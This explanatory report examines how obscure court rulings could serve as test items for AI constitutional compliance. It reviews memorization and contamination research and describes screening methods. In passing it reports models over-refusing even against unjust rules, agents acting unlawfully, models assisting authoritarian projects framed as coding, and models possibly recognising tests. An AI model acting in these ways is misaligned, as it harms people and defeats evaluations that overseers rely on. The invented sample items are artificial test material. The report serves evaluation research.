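# Obscure Lower-Court and Foreign Constitutional Rulings as Test Items for AI

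## How a court ruling becomes a test item, and why its fame matters

A test of constitutional compliance measures whether an AI system keeps to a particular country's constitution. The system might have to recognise that a police search was unlawful, or decline to help an official shut down a newspaper. Test builders need scenarios with known answers, and decided court cases are a good source because each includes facts, a dispute about what the constitution allows, and a decision with reasons. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from huge collections of text in which famous cases appear many times, so a model may simply repeat the outcome of a famous case. One way to avoid this is to use obscure rulings, which people rarely cite or discuss, from trial courts, intermediate appeal courts and less prominent foreign constitutional courts.

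Interest in such tests comes largely from government use of AI. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024, but an AI system in their place might not. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research group Forethought, lists "lawfulness / constitutional fidelity" among the qualities that evaluations should cover and calls current ways of measuring these qualities insufficient.

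AI companies also use the word "constitution" for the documents that set out how their models should behave, which are different from legal constitutions. At a Harvard panel reported in the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, openly says its document is no constitution "in the law-school sense". *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested whether models obey these documents and found that violations of Anthropic's fell from 15.0% with one Claude model to 2.0% with a later one. That result does not measure whether Claude respects the constitution of the United States or any other country.

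### Courts, holdings and precedent

A case normally starts in a trial court, which hears the witnesses, decides what happened and applies the law. The losing side can usually appeal to an intermediate court, whose judges mostly accept the trial court's account of the facts and check whether it got the law right. The highest court is above that, and in many countries it chooses the few cases it will hear.

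The holding of a case is the point of law that the court had to decide to resolve it. Judges' remarks on other matters are not part of the holding. A precedent is an earlier ruling that courts use in deciding later cases, and how firmly it binds them depends mainly on which court issued it.

Countries give final authority over the constitution to different kinds of court. The US Supreme Court heads the ordinary federal courts and hears constitutional disputes alongside cases about tax or patents. Germany has a separate Federal Constitutional Court that deals only with constitutional questions, while other courts are the highest for civil, criminal and tax matters. This report counts both as constitutional courts, since each has final authority over what its country's constitution means. Any American judge, including a trial judge, may hold a statute unconstitutional, but a German trial judge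 who thinks a modern statute is unconstitutional has to refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. A test builder looking for trial-court rulings that strike down statutes will therefore find them in the United States and hardly any in Germany.

### From ruling to item

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the main precedents: *Katz* (1967) tied the protection to a reasonable expectation of privacy, *Riley* (2014) required a warrant to search a phone that police seize on arrest, and *Carpenter* (2018) treated collecting months of phone-location records as a search. When police break these rules, courts often bar prosecutors from using the resulting evidence.

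Suppose an officer stops a driver for a broken tail light, writes the ticket, then keeps the driver's licence for another fifteen minutes while asking to look in the boot. Nothing points to a crime. The driver gives in, and the officer finds stolen power tools. The trial judge excludes the tools as evidence because the officer prolonged the stop without reasonable suspicion and the consent resulted from that unlawful delay. The case is invented, but the argument is common. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), a study of a search tool for defence lawyers, reproduces nearly the same reasoning from New Jersey.

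A test item is a scenario with a question and a label, which is the answer the test builder records as correct. To make one from this ruling, the builder copies out the facts, leaving out the names, the judge's reasoning and the result, and adds the question "Did the search violate the Fourth Amendment?" The label is "yes" because the judge ruled that it did. A model's score is the share of items, over many such items, on which its answer matches the label.

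Both the facts and the scoring need more care than this suggests. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) built items this way from European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression. The model was given the facts, which averaged about 5,000 words, and was asked whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Those facts came from the judgment itself, so they reflected the court's view of the case after hearing both sides. A judge who has already decided that a stop was too long is likely to mention the fifteen minutes and leave out much else, which gives the model a hint about the outcome.

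The other difficulty is that a model can score well by always predicting the most common outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's decision in 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on the prompt. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%, only one case fewer than the best prompt. A set of search cases in which the police nearly always lose would have the same problem.

The answer to an item can also be the court's holding instead of the result. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes CaseHOLD, a large test of this kind made from US court opinions. When American judges cite a case, they often add its holding in brackets. CaseHOLD blanks out the bracketed holding and gives the model five candidates, four of them from other citations with similar wording. The test set has 5,314 items.

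### Items about knowledge and items about conduct

All the items so far test whether the model knows what the law is or how it applies. A conduct item gives the model a task to carry out. For example, a police department might use an AI agent to run licence checks and send the results to patrol cars. A sergeant tells the agent to hold every result for fifteen minutes so that officers have time to talk drivers into a search. The score depends on whether the agent delays the results.

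Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* define *law-following AI* to include both refusing illegal orders and refusing to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The sergeant's instruction tests the first. To test the second, the sergeant could ask only for more drug seizures, and the agent might come up with the delay on its own. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests measuring more than the final act, such as whether the system asks if what it is about to do is legal.

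A conduct item needs an extra step between the ruling and the label. The judge in the tail-light case decided that a human officer had held a driver for too long. The test builder infers that an AI agent should therefore refuse the sergeant's instruction, but a reasonable person could accept the ruling and still argue about what the agent should have done. The set also needs lawful orders, or a model that refuses everything will get full marks. This is a real risk, because *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people get round even unjust and illegitimate rules. A suitable lawful counterpart to the sergeant's order would be an instruction to hold the result until a check for outstanding arrest warrants has finished, which is an ordinary part of a traffic stop.

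A model that does well on one kind of item may not do well on the other. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents harmless-looking office requests that could be carried out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU legislation, and checked each action against a list of what the legislation forbids. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs and the worst in 38.1%. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant articles made a negligible difference, although the margins of error were wide. These models are old by now, but the results still show that a model can break a rule it has been given.

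Recall, a model's ability to reproduce facts about a ruling without seeing it, distorts the two kinds of item differently. In a knowledge item, the model can give the result it remembers instead of reasoning to it, so its score is too high. In a conduct item, the model remembers who turned out to be in the wrong. *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), for example, arose after the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep Black students out of a school, as *No One Is Above the Law* recounts. A model that refuses to draft the governor's order may be refusing only because it recognises the story, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would act in the case of the sergeant and the licence checks. A model may also realise from a landmark case that it is being tested. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement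 it found.

### Recall, contamination and the famous case

A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes test material or text that reveals the answers. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues write in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that contamination inflates accuracy, because the score partly reflects what the model has stored. They cite an experiment in which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a new, unpublished version of a well-known set of school mathematics problems than on the original.

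A court ruling can be in a model's training data (contamination) without the model being able to reproduce its result (recall). Rulings are public documents, and collections such as the Harvard Law Library's, from which CaseHOLD comes, hold them in bulk. It is therefore safest to assume that most obscure American rulings are somewhere in the training data. Test designers hope that a model cannot reproduce the result of a ruling that appeared only once or twice among trillions of words.

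*Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) makes a poor test item because a model can answer it by association alone. Police in Phoenix questioned Ernesto Miranda for two hours without telling him that he could have a lawyer, and he signed a confession. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not use it. Even if an item changes the name and the city, a model can still get from "confession, no warning" to "inadmissible", because films, textbooks and news reports all make that link. If the item instead has the man walk into the police station by himself, free to leave at any time, the missing warning no longer keeps the confession out, because the *Miranda* rule covers only people in custody. A model should notice this change if it is reasoning, but may well miss it if it is reciting. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in public schools, is an even worse item, because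 practically every text that raises the question "may a state run separate schools for Black and white children?" also gives the answer.

In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorized cases, especially popular and much-discussed ones, so they switched to judgments published from April 2025 onwards. This only partly solved the problem, because GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025.

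Recall spoils a test item only when the model remembers that item's own answer. Remembering other law is proper. A model shouldn't have to work out the Fourth Amendment from scratch, and a good lawyer answers the tail-light question partly by remembering precedents about traffic stops.

### The argument for obscure rulings

The case for using obscure rulings has three premises:

1. Models recall obscure rulings poorly.
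2. Poor recall makes the score a better measure of legal reasoning.
3. The ruling supplies a correct label.

Each can fail while the other two hold. The first fails if a model has stored a ruling that lawyers ignore, for example because many websites copied its text.

The second fails if the model finds some other way to answer without the reasoning. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) shows a CaseHOLD item about a search at sea in which words such as "Coast Guard" and "vessel" hint at the answer, and only one of the five options mentions the high seas. A model could get it right by matching words, without remembering the case or knowing much law. When Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an expert's step-by-step guide to the court's method, law students rated its reasoning as more thorough (4.45 out of 5, up from 3.95), but its predictions got no better. This is weak evidence because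 there were so few cases, but it suggests that agreement with a court can be a poor measure of reasoning even when the cases are recent. Unfamiliar law adds another problem. A model may reason well but fail an item from a little-known foreign court because it doesn't know that country's rules.

The third premise fails if the court got the law wrong. If an appeal court later reversed the judge in the tail-light case, the label would still be "yes", and the test would mark down every model that reasoned as the appeal court did. A label is evidence of the ground truth, meaning what is in fact correct, and a single trial judge's decision is weaker evidence than a supreme court's. This is a problem for the proposal because the rulings that models are least likely to have memorized often come from courts whose decisions carry the least weight.

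### What existing tests draw on

No published test of compliance with a national constitution appears to take its items from obscure rulings. The nearest tests of AI conduct mostly use invented situations, and none of the three described here takes its labels from a court. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall wrote 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods and ran them on five models in March 2026. Other AI models graded how far each one resisted. Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, but all five models went along with nearly everything when the same kind of project was presented as a routine coding job. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how models respond to requests that would shift power. In one request, the head of a national records commission wants to take over a citizens' assembly's authority to settle disputed facts, and 18 of 24 models refused to help. *AuAu*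 (2026) starts from a psychological measure of authoritarian attitudes.

Other conduct tests are also based on law, but they use written rules rather than court rulings. EU-Agent-Bench uses EU legislation, as does LARA, a set of simulated office jobs described in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) takes its 519 prompts from US military legal doctrine.

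The tests that do use court decisions measure something other than compliance. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) relies on opinions of the US Supreme Court, about the most discussed court there is. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) has models label the method of interpretation in each sentence of decisions by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Raina and colleagues come closest in form, but they use rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a treaty between states rather than a national constitution. CaseHOLD includes lower-court decisions but tests only whether a model can match a holding to a passage.

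No published experiment seems to have compared famous and obscure constitutional rulings to see which better predict how a model will behave. The case for using obscure rulings therefore rests on evidence from other legal tests, which measure how well models remember case law, predict judgments and identify holdings.

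## What makes a ruling hard for a model to recall

The first premise is that models recall obscure rulings poorly. "Obscure" can mean that a low court issued the ruling, that few later rulings cite it, that few people have written about it, or that its text is not freely available. These traits often occur together, but a test builder who selects for only one may end up with rulings the model knows well.

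### Four kinds of obscurity

Some trial-court rulings are widely known, so a filter that only looks for trial courts would let them into the test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal trial judge in Manhattan penalised lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The story made national news, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point to a federal appeal court and a California one that have since quoted the ruling. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), a constitutional case, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania barred a school board from presenting "intelligent design" as an alternative to evolution. Nobody appealed, so the ruling binds no other court, yet journalists and scholars have written about it ever since.

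A ruling can also have the highest authority an American court can give and still have almost no readers. The US Supreme Court has published opinions since the 1790s, and courts now have little reason to cite the many that settled disputes over ships or land titles.

Courts can also cite a ruling often even though it gets little public commentary. *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), on when a judge may decide a civil case without a trial, is one of the decisions federal courts cite most, but few people outside the legal profession have heard of it. There is little evidence on how commentary alone affects a model's recall. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of AI answers about Australian law, found a hallucination rate (the rate of false answers) of 56% for family law, which is mostly federal, and 68% for crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters. It suggests that models may do better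 on laws that more websites and blog posts discuss, but it didn't test this.

A ruling may also be harder to recall if its text is not freely available. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial databases charge more. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs on CourtListener, a free collection run by a nonprofit, and could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Some of those rulings may be on the site without the commercial database's reference number, so the share of missing texts is probably smaller. One citation the lookup missed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished trial-court order from 2006 that another federal trial court had quoted. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally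 complete from 2001, so even a low court's recent ruling is usually easy to get.

Missing text is the only one of the four factors that might keep a ruling out of the training data altogether. Even then, a model can learn the outcome from another document, as it might with *Walters*. The other three factors mostly affect how often the ruling appears in the data.

### Why repetition matters more than presence

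AI developers can get lower-court rulings in bulk from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, CourtListener and the Pile of Law, which packages court opinions with other legal texts for training language models. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) takes it as known that language models have trained on the raw text of American case law. Whether a model can recall a particular ruling depends heavily on how often the ruling's content appeared in its training data.

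The best evidence on how repetition affects recall comes from an experiment with controlled training data. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added passages to one model's data in each pair. The passages included book extracts, invented biographies, test questions and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers randomly assigned the number of copies of each passage, from none to 256. Passages with many copies were therefore no simpler or more famous on average than those with few, so differences in recall could be attributed to repetition.

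Memorization rose with the number of copies and fell with the amount of other text. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorized less than one trained on 100 billion. A model given the passages only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while a model given them only in the last quarter had memorized more than one given them throughout.

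*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025), a survey, describes a finding that memorization rises more than proportionally with duplication, and that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed.

If anything, this kind of cleaning widens the gap between famous and obscure rulings. It can remove duplicate copies of an obscure ruling that several websites host, but it leaves the later opinions, textbooks and news stories that describe a famous ruling in different words. Thousands of documents retell *Miranda* this way, while there may be none that retell the tail-light ruling. Such retellings seem to make facts easier to retrieve than identical copies do. Wei and colleagues trained one model on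 reworded versions of the invented biographies and another on identical copies. At high levels of repetition, the larger model trained on reworded versions was better at answering questions that gave only the person's name.

Two of the HUBBLE results count against a simple version of this account. First, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise scores on three of the test sets, at least in models trained on the smaller amount of text, so a model may still recall a ruling that appears only once. Second, the researchers expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from unpopular ones, because other web pages discuss popular books, but they found almost no difference. This second result is a weaker objection because it concerns the exact wording of the books. Articles about a novel rarely repeat its sentences, whereas articles about a court ruling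 nearly always report who won.

A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could fill in a missing personal detail almost perfectly after training on 16 copies, if the prompt included most of the surrounding text. It was much less accurate when given only the person's name. A test item that quotes the facts from a judgment supplies this kind of surrounding text. A model might therefore recall nothing about a ruling from its name but still draw on memory when it sees the judge's own sentences. Rewriting the facts in different words should weaken that cue.

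These findings don't establish a number of copies below which a ruling is unlikely to be memorized. The largest HUBBLE model is much smaller than current commercial models. More training text dilutes each ruling, but larger models memorize from fewer copies. Outsiders also don't know when a particular text appeared in a model's training.

### Recall by court level in 2023

Dahl and colleagues provide the fullest measurement of what models recall about courts at different levels. They tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current ones, but they remain the main evidence that lower-court rulings are hard to recall.

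The researchers drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, which are trial courts. They spread the sample over years and places. All the cases came from the standard printed volumes, which leave out many district-court rulings, so the sample probably missed the most obscure ones.

They then asked the models more than 800,000 questions across fourteen tasks, giving the name or citation of a case but not its text. For nine tasks, such as naming the court that decided the case or the author of the opinion, the researchers had the right answers on record. For the other five, such as stating the central holding, they had no answer key, so they asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's answers, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. This method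 missed false answers that a model repeated, so the rates for these five tasks are minimums.

On the tasks with recorded answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district-court cases. This pattern is less consistent in individual tasks. The table gives GPT-4's error rates for the twelve tasks that covered more than one level of court.

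| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the case exists | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Give the citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Name the opinion's author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Say whether the court affirmed or reversed | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Quote from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
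| Describe the facts | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 71% |
| Describe how the case reached the court | at least 47% | at least 66% | at least 73% |
| Describe the subsequent history | at least 8% | at least 45% | at least 48% |
| State the core legal question | at least 57% | at least 81% | at least 76% |
| State the central holding | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The steady fall in accuracy from the Supreme Court to the district courts depends heavily on the task of naming the court, which is easier for Supreme Court cases. The prompt included the citation, which names the series of volumes. One series contains only Supreme Court cases, so a model can get every one of them right without recalling anything. For a district-court case, it has to choose among 94 courts. Averaged over the other five recorded-answer tasks that covered all three levels, GPT-4's error rate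 was highest for the Supreme Court, at 67%, followed by 63% for the courts of appeals and 58% for the district courts. The other three models still did best on the Supreme Court, but their results for the two lower levels were practically equal.

GPT-4's reversed order probably doesn't mean that it knew trial courts better, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as "not an error". They report that refusals were generally rare, but some of the results are hard to explain otherwise. GPT-4's error rate when quoting from court of appeals opinions was 0.1% without worked examples in the prompt and 64% with three. Seeing three examples is unlikely to have made it lose the ability to quote thousands of opinions. More likely, it declined to quote until the examples showed that an answer was expected.

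The tasks closest to a test item's label are identifying the outcome and the holding. When asked whether a court affirmed or reversed, all four models did about as well as a coin toss, except that GPT-4 did slightly better on Supreme Court cases. This task excluded district courts because they rarely hear appeals. The study therefore did not directly measure whether models recalled who won at trial, which is what a builder using trial-court rulings most needs to know.

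All four models did worst at recalling the central holding in courts of appeals cases, and slightly better in district court cases. There were only 100 cases per level, so small differences mean little. GPT-4 did much worse on the courts of appeals than on the Supreme Court, but these results don't suggest that district court holdings are any harder to recall than those of the courts of appeals.

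The true error rates on holdings were probably much higher. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these model-written holdings, one per case, by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The contradiction method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were correct. This is encouraging for test builders, since the 2023 models recalled even less than the published rates imply, but it also shows that consistent answers are not evidence of recall.

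### Prominence, place and age

The study's results within the Supreme Court are more useful than its comparison between court levels, because every case comes from the same court. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, which scores a case by how often other cases cite it and gives more weight to citations from much-cited cases. Error rates fell as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the fall became much steeper at around the 90th percentile, so most of the benefit of prominence went to about a tenth of the Supreme Court's cases. Llama 2 showed no such change. A test builder could choose a ruling from the other nine-tenths and get some of the protection against recall that a trial-court ruling is supposed to offer, while still using a label backed by the highest court.

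Age also had an effect. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases from the later twentieth century, especially those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and the most on the oldest and newest cases. New cases have had little time to collect citations and commentary, which fits the account based on repetition. This makes them attractive test items, but later models may recall any that become famous.

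The models' accuracy also varied among the courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states called a circuit. On cases since 1982, the four models together made the fewest errors for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and for the Second, Third and First, which cover New York, Pennsylvania, Maine and their neighbours. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country, and did worst on the D.C. Circuit in Washington, which lawyers generally consider the most influential court of appeals.

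Dahl and colleagues call the D.C. result counterintuitive and do not explain it. One possible reason is that the map partly reflects guessing. The researchers found that models named the best-known answers too often when a question had many possible answers. A model that guesses "Ninth Circuit" by default will be right about many Ninth Circuit cases without recalling any of them. Whatever the cause, a court's reputation among lawyers was a poor guide to how well models did on its rulings. A test builder who avoided the D.C. Circuit because of its prestige would have excluded the appeal-court rulings on which these models did worst.

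### Whether the gap persists

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) still quotes the range of 58% to 88%, but adds that models have improved "by leaps and bounds" since 2023. Test builders need to know whether that improvement extends to little-known rulings.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that it has. They collected court filings in which AI had invented citations and worked out what prompts might have produced them. They then gave 92 such prompts, each asking for a legal document with supporting cases, to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number.

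About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The models also moved away from landmark cases. The typical (median) case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, but for GPT-4o the figure was as low as 105. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates, so citing less famous cases doesn't by itself lead to more invented ones.

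This is a real change from 2023. A model that gives the correct name, volume and page of a case with 105 citations has stored something about it, and half of the cases behind that median had fewer. But this is limited evidence about obscure rulings. A case with 105 citations is still far better known than the tail-light ruling, which may have none. The models also chose which cases to cite, and naturally chose ones they could name. A model asked about a little-known ruling picked at random has no such choice. A correct reference also does not show that the model can identify who won, and the study does not break down its results by court level.

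A stricter test gives a much lower estimate of what models can reproduce. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could list, without a search tool, the cases cited in each of 1,000 American opinions from the past decade. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. But a model can recall a ruling's outcome and still be unable to list the cases it cites, so this result doesn't settle how well models recall outcomes.

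The same researchers also described each case without names and asked the models to identify it. This task is closer to recognising a test item, and the scores were far higher, at 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74 for GPT-5-mini. But these scores are hard to trust. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, more than Claude, though it is unlikely to have stored more case law. Another AI model marked the answers, perhaps too leniently. If even part of the result is genuine, removing the names from an item does not stop a model from recognising the case.

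No published study from late 2026 appears to measure recall separately for each level of court. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) finds that accuracy varies with the level of the court, but it gave its models the decision to read, so it measures reading rather than recall. It also looked for signs of memory by comparing results on older decisions with results on those from 2025 onwards. Every model scored lower on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Two models whose training had ended before 2025 dropped no more than the rest, which suggests that seeing the older decisions in training helped little.

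In *Commit or Abstain?*, the strongest current models picked the right holding from a citation alone in about three of four items, although each case's holding had been restated by at least one later court. Current models clearly recall far more case law than 2023 models did, so a builder cannot use the older error rates to identify rulings that models still recall poorly. Few citations and few retellings predict poor recall better than a low court does, but the builder still has to check each candidate ruling against the model under test.

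## Testing whether a model recalls a particular ruling

The second premise, that poor recall makes a score more informative, is true only if models that recall a ruling use that memory when they answer. A law student who knows how *Miranda* ended can still work through an exam question from the facts, and a model might do the same. If it does, replacing a famous ruling with an obscure one gains nothing and gives up legal authority. A test builder therefore needs to know both whether the model recalls a ruling and whether its answer relies on that recall.

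A ruling's obscurity doesn't show whether a model recalls it. Wei and colleagues found that even one copy of a text in the training data can affect a model's answers. Models also differ widely in what they have stored, so results for one don't carry over to another. Volodymyr Ovcharov, who built *Multi-Legal-Bench*, had earlier found that models could often answer legal exam questions from the answer options alone, and that removing the questions one model could answer this way did not stop another from doing the same with those that remained. A test builder therefore has to check each ruling with each model, and check again when the developer releases a new version.

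### Recall and reliance in CaseHOLD

In CaseHOLD, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks the holding of a case that the passage cites. If the model relies on recognising the cited case, its accuracy should fall when a researcher hides which case it is.

Chuck Arvin tested for recall in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage with made-up case names, years, page numbers and courts. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to change the legal reasoning. In a passage about moving lawsuits from state to federal court, for example, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide* and the Fifth Circuit became the Sixth. GPT-4o's F1 score, which is almost the same as its accuracy on this test, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

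Arvin took some confidence from this result but called it inconclusive. One reason for caution is that a typical rewrite changed only about a tenth of the passage. The example about federal courts kept its quotations from other opinions and the statute's section numbers, so a model that had stored the original passage might still have recognised it.

In October 2026, M. Mikail Demir repeated the test with newer models in *Commit or Abstain?*. GPT-6 Luna rewrote 500 randomly chosen items. Demir dropped 76 because the rewriting had changed too much and 18 because an automatic check could not locate the citation, leaving 406. Each model answered four versions of every item: the original, one with fictitious names and citations, one without the cited case's citation, and one with only that citation and the five options. Jev, pplx-decider, d1-ultra and GPT-6 Luna Decisions are "decision models",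 which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and ranks the models by their scores on the citation-only version. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Citation only | Original | Names and citations replaced | Citation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4 | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 71.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 |
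| d1-ultra | 63.1 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.0 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 46.6 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 45.3 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 41.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 41.1 | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.7 | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time from the citation alone. This probably overstates recall somewhat, because a case name can hint at the subject. For example, a citation to a lawsuit against AT&T makes an option about telephone charges more likely. The experiment also didn't test the model on the options alone, so the score without any recall may be higher than 20%.

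Yet replacing the names and citations lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, or roughly 2 to 23 items out of 406. The models that recalled the most cases didn't lose the most, which suggests that the losses didn't come from taking away a useful memory. Mistral Small lost 5.7 points although it did poorly when given only the citation, while pplx-decider, which recalled far more cases, lost 0.7. Much of the loss may come from the rewriting itself. Removing the citation is a cleaner change, and it lowered Gemini's score the most (5.2 points). Gemini had the best recall, so it may have relied on memory a little.

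Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, made a smaller change to CaseHOLD items. They replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in 24 items and gave these to small open-weight models. The chosen holding changed in 0% to 21.7% of the items, depending on the model. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the rest of the passage may be enough to identify the holding without the name.

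That redundancy limits what all three experiments can establish. If a model can answer an item from either the passage or memory, hiding the case's identity prevents it from using memory, but it can use the passage to give the same answer, even if it used memory the first time. The experiments therefore show that models rarely *need* recall to do well on CaseHOLD, but they are weaker evidence that models don't use it.

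Another of Demir's results suggests that models mostly choose the option that best fits the passage. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of the listed holdings". Gemini still picked a holding in 37.8% of them, and the other five generative models did so in 62% to 86%. A model that checked the options against its memory of the case should have chosen "none" more often. But language models generally tend to avoid "none", so this result doesn't rule out recall.

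### Why items about outcomes may be different

A CaseHOLD passage usually contains a lot of legal reasoning. In the example about federal courts, the opinion quotes another court, which saw "no valid reason" to turn down a case when the parties could fix a procedural mistake. The opinion then cites another case, whose holding the model must supply. Someone who had never heard of that case could make a fair guess from the passage.

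An item that asks for a case's outcome gives the model much less help, because the builder has deliberately removed the reasoning and left only facts that may support either side. A remembered result is more useful when nothing else settles a close case, so the small losses on CaseHOLD may not carry over to the kind of item this proposal needs.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* gives some idea of how hard such items are. Ovcharov built it from the official court databases of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, using labels already in them, such as the type of court or the subject of the case. In one task, available only for France, the model reads the facts section of a decision, with the ruling removed, and has to give the outcome. The best of nine models, Claude Sonnet 5, got 44.2% right. Always giving the most common of the seven outcomes would have scored 32%.

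This result is partly good news for test builders. The decisions were public, and the models saw the facts in the court's own words, which should have helped them remember the outcomes. If they had remembered most of them, they would have scored far higher. But the result doesn't show that constitutional rulings are equally safe. Nearly all the French decisions (93%) came from the Cour de cassation, which decides whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. An item that shows only the facts may leave out the legal point that decided such a case.

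### Screening a candidate ruling

A builder can't assume that CaseHOLD's results apply, so each candidate ruling needs its own checks:

1. Ask the model for the outcome, giving only the name of the case.
2. Give the model the facts without names, and ask it to name the case.
3. Change a fact that decides the case, and see whether the answer changes.
4. Compare the model's scores on rulings from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

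The first two tests check for recall, and the third checks whether the model relies on something other than the facts. The fourth can reveal an effect of recall across a whole set of items but gives little evidence about any single ruling. The model should not have web search during any of these tests.

Suppose the invented tail-light case is called *State v. Pell* and a trial judge decided it in 2019. For the first check, the builder asks the model twenty times, in different wordings, whether the judge in *Pell* excluded the evidence. The model answers "no" fourteen times. Those answers alone are weak evidence of recall, because they may reflect only a general expectation that judges let evidence in. The builder therefore asks the same question using the names of several cases that do not exist. If the model answers "no" about equally often for those, its answers about *Pell* show no sign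 of recall.

Skipping this comparison and discarding every ruling whose outcome the model gets right would make the model look worse than it is. A model that knows none of the rulings but always guesses "evidence admitted" will be right about every ruling in which the judge admitted the evidence. The builder would discard all of those and keep only rulings that go against the model's guess. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it picked a holding although none was correct.

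The first check misses memories that the case name doesn't trigger. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model might recall nothing when given the name *State v. Pell* but still recall the outcome when given the facts about the tail light, the licence and the power tools.

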